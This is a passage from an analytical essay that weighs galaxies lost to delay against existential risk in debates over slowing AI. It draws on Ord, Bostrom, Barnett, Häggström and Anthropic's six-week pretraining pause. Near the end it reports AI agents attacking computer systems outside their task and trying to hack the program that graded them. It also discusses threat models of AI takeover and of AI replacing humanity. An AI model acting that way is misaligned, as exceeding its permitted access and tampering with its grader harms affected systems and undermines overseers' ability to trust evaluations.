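The lost galaxies matter only in the last row, where they are the only reason ever to stop waiting. In the first row, ignoring them would lengthen the 28-year wait by less than 90 seconds. Rivals also make little difference. With no background risk, a yearly loss eight times Ord's figure would shorten the best wait from 250 years to about 220.

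The result depends far more on how quickly the step becomes safer. If its risk halved every century instead of every decade, a background risk of 1 in 1,000 would be enough to make any delay a mistake. If waiting brought no improvement, even a loss of one part in 5.5 billion would be a reason to go now. On Ord's figure, a very small benefit could justify a delay, but it would still have to outweigh the loss.

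### Delaying one technology or everything

In the example, safety work continues while the civilisation delays the dangerous step. If all progress slowed equally, safety work would slow too, and the civilisation would face the same risk later.

Ord examines the opposite case, speeding everything up, in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines that science, technology, the economy and moral norms all move ahead by a year, so that humanity reaches every later stage a year sooner. Whether this is good depends on what eventually ends humanity:

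- If the end has a fixed date, as with an asteroid or the death of the sun, humanity skips a year at today's quality of life and gains one at the final, presumably higher, quality.
- If the end comes at a certain stage of development, as with the invention of a weapon that soon destroys everyone, it also comes a year sooner. Humanity skips a year at today's quality and gets nothing in return.

Ord compares the second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall. Ord doesn't say which kind of end is more likely. He objects that the usual economic case for faster progress leaves out this question, often by assuming that progress continues for ever. He is not arguing that progress is bad.

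Galaxies move out of reach on a fixed schedule, whatever stage of development humanity has reached, so a general slowdown would still lose three of them for each year of delay. If humanity's end comes when it reaches a certain stage, each year of delay would also postpone that end by a year. But the extra year would be lived on one planet at today's quality of life, and the galaxies would be worth far more if humanity would otherwise have gone on to settle the affectable universe. A slowdown is therefore much easier to justify when it applies to a dangerous technology and does not slow work on protection. Ord calls changing the balance in this way "differential progress".

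### Whether lower risk changes the long run

One possible objection is that the cost of delay, though tiny, may still exceed the benefit. Suppose the chance of human extinction this year is one in 100 million, and that if humans did go extinct, there would be a one in 100 chance that nobody else would make good use of the resources. Removing all extinction risk for a year would then save one part in 10 billion of the future's value, which is less than the loss from delaying expansion by a year.

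The "one in a hundred" figure is not absurd. Commenting on *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that someone could reasonably give a 90% chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth, and a 90% chance that aliens would settle the same planetary systems. If these chances are independent and the replacements would be about as good as humanity, extinction would lose only 1% of the value.

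But if aliens would make good use of the galaxies that humanity never reaches, losing galaxies to delay also matters less, and this part of the discount cancels. The figure of one in 100 million is also hard to defend once it has to include wars and engineered diseases. Extinction is not the only danger, either. A permanent global dictatorship, or a takeover by AI systems with worthless goals, would prevent a better successor from taking humanity's place. In the invented example above, the first year of waiting cuts the risk of the step by about 0.7 percentage points. Even if only a hundredth of that counted as a lasting gain, it would be about 370,000 times the loss from delaying expansion by a year.

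A second version of the objection is that the effects of almost everything people do fade within a few centuries. This is probably true of most actions, but Ord gives a reason to treat existential catastrophes as an exception. They could happen in our own time, people can prevent them, and recovery from one would be impossible.

Preventing one catastrophe achieves much less if another is likely to follow soon. If the risk stayed at 1 in 10,000 per year, humanity would last another 10,000 years on average, and escaping this year's danger would add little to that. Humanity would also have almost no chance of reaching another galaxy, so it would lose almost nothing as galaxies moved out of reach. Losing those galaxies matters only if the risk eventually becomes very low, and in that case getting safely through the dangerous period is worth far more than leaving a few years earlier.

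## What the figure settles in disputes over slowing AI

Longtermists, who give great weight to how our actions affect the very distant future, have a two-step argument for slowing AI development. The first step is that delay forfeits almost nothing on a cosmic scale, and the second is that it lowers the existential risk from AI by giving researchers time to make powerful systems safe. Ord's figure supports only the first step. A ten-year delay forfeits about one part in 550 million of the reachable universe, so it is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by more than that, but cosmology can't show whether it would.

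Because the loss of galaxies is so small, the case for or against slowing AI depends almost entirely on whether a slowdown makes catastrophe more or less likely. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, describes how a long pause could make things worse. Governments might never lift it, just as Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. As computing gets cheaper, more people could train advanced AI, and Barnett suspects that only a global police state could enforce a ban for more than a few decades. If a ten-year pause brought even a one-in-a-million chance of permanent tyranny, the expected loss would be about 550 times the loss of galaxies from the delay.

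Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who favours faster development, argues against Bostrom's 2003 paper rather than Ord's. He cites Bostrom's claim that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, and mentions Ord for other ideas, such as a "long reflection" before humanity builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Ord's figure justifies an even longer delay, but this makes no difference in practice because any delay that governments might impose would last years or decades.

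Barnett also questions Bostrom's assumption that a delay would not change how good the eventual civilisation is. Cultures change over time, and people who fear that AI systems will have the wrong values should also consider how a long pause would affect human values. If a ten-year delay made the future 0.1% better or worse, that change would be about 550,000 times as large as the loss from galaxies becoming unreachable.

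### Barnett's objections and the replies

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster development for its benefits to people now alive, mainly better medicine and greater prosperity. He argues that the distant future does not outweigh these benefits, mainly because AI could kill everyone without leaving the universe empty. An asteroid impact might leave nobody to settle space, but AI systems that had destroyed humanity would probably build their own civilisation and expand. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", in which eight billion people would die but the resources that Bostrom and Ord count would still be used.

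Some AI catastrophes would leave no successor. Toby Tremlett, commenting on Barnett's post, gives the example of someone misusing AI to develop biological weapons that kill everyone before AI systems can keep the power stations running. Even a successor that spread across the universe might be worth little, because it might not be conscious. Barnett thinks this worry wrongly treats biological brains as special. But another commenter, Dylan Richardson, points out that AI minds could be conscious but very unlike ours, perhaps with experiences that begin and end with each task.

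David Denkenberger objects that the loss from AI replacing humanity would be astronomical unless an AI civilisation were worth almost exactly as much as a human one. By Ord's figure, a ten-year delay that lowered the risk of replacement by one percentage point would be worthwhile if the human future were better than the AI one by more than about one part in 5.5 million.

Denkenberger is right that such a close match is very unlikely, but this doesn't show which future would be better. Someone who thinks an AI civilisation is equally likely to be better or worse than a human one should expect no gain on average from preventing replacement. The case for delay therefore needs a reason to prefer the human future, most obviously that our descendants will probably share more of our values than AI systems that had just killed everyone.

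Barnett replied to Denkenberger that preventing a takeover now may only postpone the loss of human control, by a very short time in astronomical terms. Denkenberger answered that the stakes remain astronomical even if humans are 99.9999999% certain to lose control eventually. That may be true, but it would not justify a delay at those odds. If human control has a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point gains at most one part in 100 billion of the future's value, less than a single year's delay loses. Denkenberger's argument does work if losing control is very likely but not practically certain. If the chance of lasting is 1%, for example, the gain is up to one part in 10,000, or 55,000 times the loss from ten years' delay.

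Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what housing policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years, and he sees no reason to trust far longer forecasts about AI. Charlie Guthmann replies that some broad outcomes are easier to foresee than the details. An observer five million years ago could not have described human history, but might have guessed that the arrival of humans would be bad for chimpanzees. Extinction is similar because its effects are permanent. If Barnett is right, we should ignore both the galaxies lost to delay and the settlements that extinction would prevent, which makes Ord's figure irrelevant to the dispute.

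On the second step of the longtermist argument, Barnett expects delay to do little for safety. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. He thinks AI is improving in the same way, and sees no evidence that the good behaviour of current models is a pretence. This is a reasonable account of ordinary faults, but the method works only if somebody survives each accident and can learn from it. The commenter titotal adds that people adapt more easily to gradual change, which makes Barnett's argument an odd reason for going faster.

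Events since January 2026 have weakened Barnett's case. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that graded them. The incident shows that models which behave well with users can behave dangerously elsewhere, though it doesn't show that AI systems are hiding long-term plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers of capable models from the weak ones they had. He believes that now even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

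Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this is too optimistic. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Ord's figure cannot settle this disagreement. If a ten-year delay is judged by its effect on expansion into space, even a one-in-a-million change in risk, up or down, would decide whether it was worthwhile, and we cannot detect a change that small with any available evidence.

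### Ten years for one percentage point

Barnett's remaining objection is that the delay would harm people alive today. He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by only one, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in the meantime.

Measured in galaxies, a ten-year delay is well worth it if it raises our chance of reaching them by one percentage point. One per cent of the galaxies within reach is about 170 million, so the gain in expectation is roughly 5.5 million times the loss of about 30 galaxies from the delay.

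If only present lives count, the same trade looks bad. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point prevents 80 million deaths in expectation, out of a population of eight billion. Bostrom puts current deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million in ten years. That is well below Barnett's "nearly a billion", but almost eight times the number of deaths the delay would prevent.

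| Delay | Fall in extinction risk | Cosmic gain divided by cosmic loss | Expected deaths prevented | Deaths during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 points | 550 million | 800 million | 62 million |
| 5 years | 5 points | 55 million | 400 million | 310 million |
| 10 years | 1 point | 5.5 million | 80 million | 620 million |

If we count only people now alive, a delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points a year to be worthwhile. A reduction of one part in 5.5 billion a year is enough if we count everything humanity could eventually reach in space. A short, effective slowdown could meet both thresholds. For example, if AI carried a 10% risk of extinction and a well-timed five-year slowdown halved it, even people who cared only about those now alive would have reason to wait.

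The last column of the table assumes that AI would have prevented every death. Guthmann doubts that the benefits would come so quickly, since drug approval alone takes at least seven years. But a fixed lag doesn't reduce the harm of delay much, because a ten-year delay would still lead to ten years' worth of preventable deaths, only later. The share of deaths that AI could prevent matters more. If AI could prevent half of them, the break-even point would fall to about 0.4 percentage points a year. And if AI cured diseases without slowing ageing, counting all deaths equally would be misleading, because people who die at 85 would have lost only a few years, whereas extinction would also kill every child.

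### Bostrom's 2026 model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom works out when launching superintelligent AI would be best for people alive now. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, he assumes the average person would live another 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. With it, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

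Suppose that launching now carries a chance x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

This figure depends on the assumptions that the only alternative is never to launch and that AI would stop people from ageing. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the same formula would give a limit of 33%.

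Bostrom then assumes that safety improves with time and considers when to launch. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly, and if it improves very slowly, many people would die before the risk fell much. If people care less about years of life further in the future, the best delay generally gets longer, because the centuries they might gain count for less. A large improvement in the quality of life can reverse this effect, since impatient people want the better life to start soon. In many of the cases he examines, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

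The short delays follow from the same kind of stopping rule as the earlier example, in which a step carried a 10% risk that halved every decade. The best wait there was 250 years if only lost galaxies counted against waiting. In Bostrom's model, the yearly chance that a person now alive will die counts against waiting instead. That chance is 1 in 40, about 140 million times the proportion of galaxies lost each year. With the same 10% risk halving every decade, his model recommends launching immediately. If the risk halved every year, the best delay would be about 19 months in his model and 28 years if only lost galaxies counted.

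Bostrom has not retracted his 2003 argument, and he restates its result in a footnote to the new paper. His advice there differs because he takes the person-affecting view, which excludes the possible future people he counted in 2003. He leaves the "impersonal" view, which includes them, for later work.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that stating the restriction is not enough. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that it lets Bostrom disown reckless advice as the mere output of a calculation, while policymakers may still act on it. He also makes two criticisms that apply even if only existing people count:

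- Bostrom mostly measures people's well-being and not what they want. Many people care about future generations, and Häggström expects that most would reject out of hand a large risk of human extinction in return for a chance of living to 1,000.
- Bostrom does not discuss consent. Häggström thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

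The second criticism exposes a weakness in the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. Someone might rationally choose an operation with a high chance of death, but that does not entitle anyone to perform it on eight billion people. Häggström's point about preferences also means that the 97% limit is the limit for people who care only about how long they can expect to live, not the one existing people would choose for themselves.

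### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision.

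Delaying expansion into space by the same six weeks would put about a third of a galaxy out of reach, or one part in 48 billion of the total. But other companies carry on during those six weeks, and so does research at Anthropic. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project's model estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, which the group considers a slight underestimate. Delaying expansion by that much would lose about a fiftieth of a galaxy.

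Other measures could cause a delay longer than the measure itself. Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The wait recurs with every new model, but research continues meanwhile with the best model already in use. A 126-day delay would put about one galaxy out of reach, if the arrival of superintelligence determines when expansion starts.

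Six weeks of security work could help even if Anthropic's delay didn't push back dangerous capabilities at all. Counting present lives, a delay of two to three days would lead to at most about 340,000 to 510,000 deaths. To offset them, the work would have to lower the risk of extinction by between 1 in 24,000 and 1 in 16,000. On the cosmic count, a reduction of about 1 in 800 billion would be enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would have had little effect, good or bad.

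A much longer delay by one company could do harm. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In another comment on the same post, Roger Dearnaley imagines that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. On those odds, if Anthropic stopped and a rival replaced it, the expected loss would be a fifth of the future's value, equivalent to 3.4 billion galaxies.
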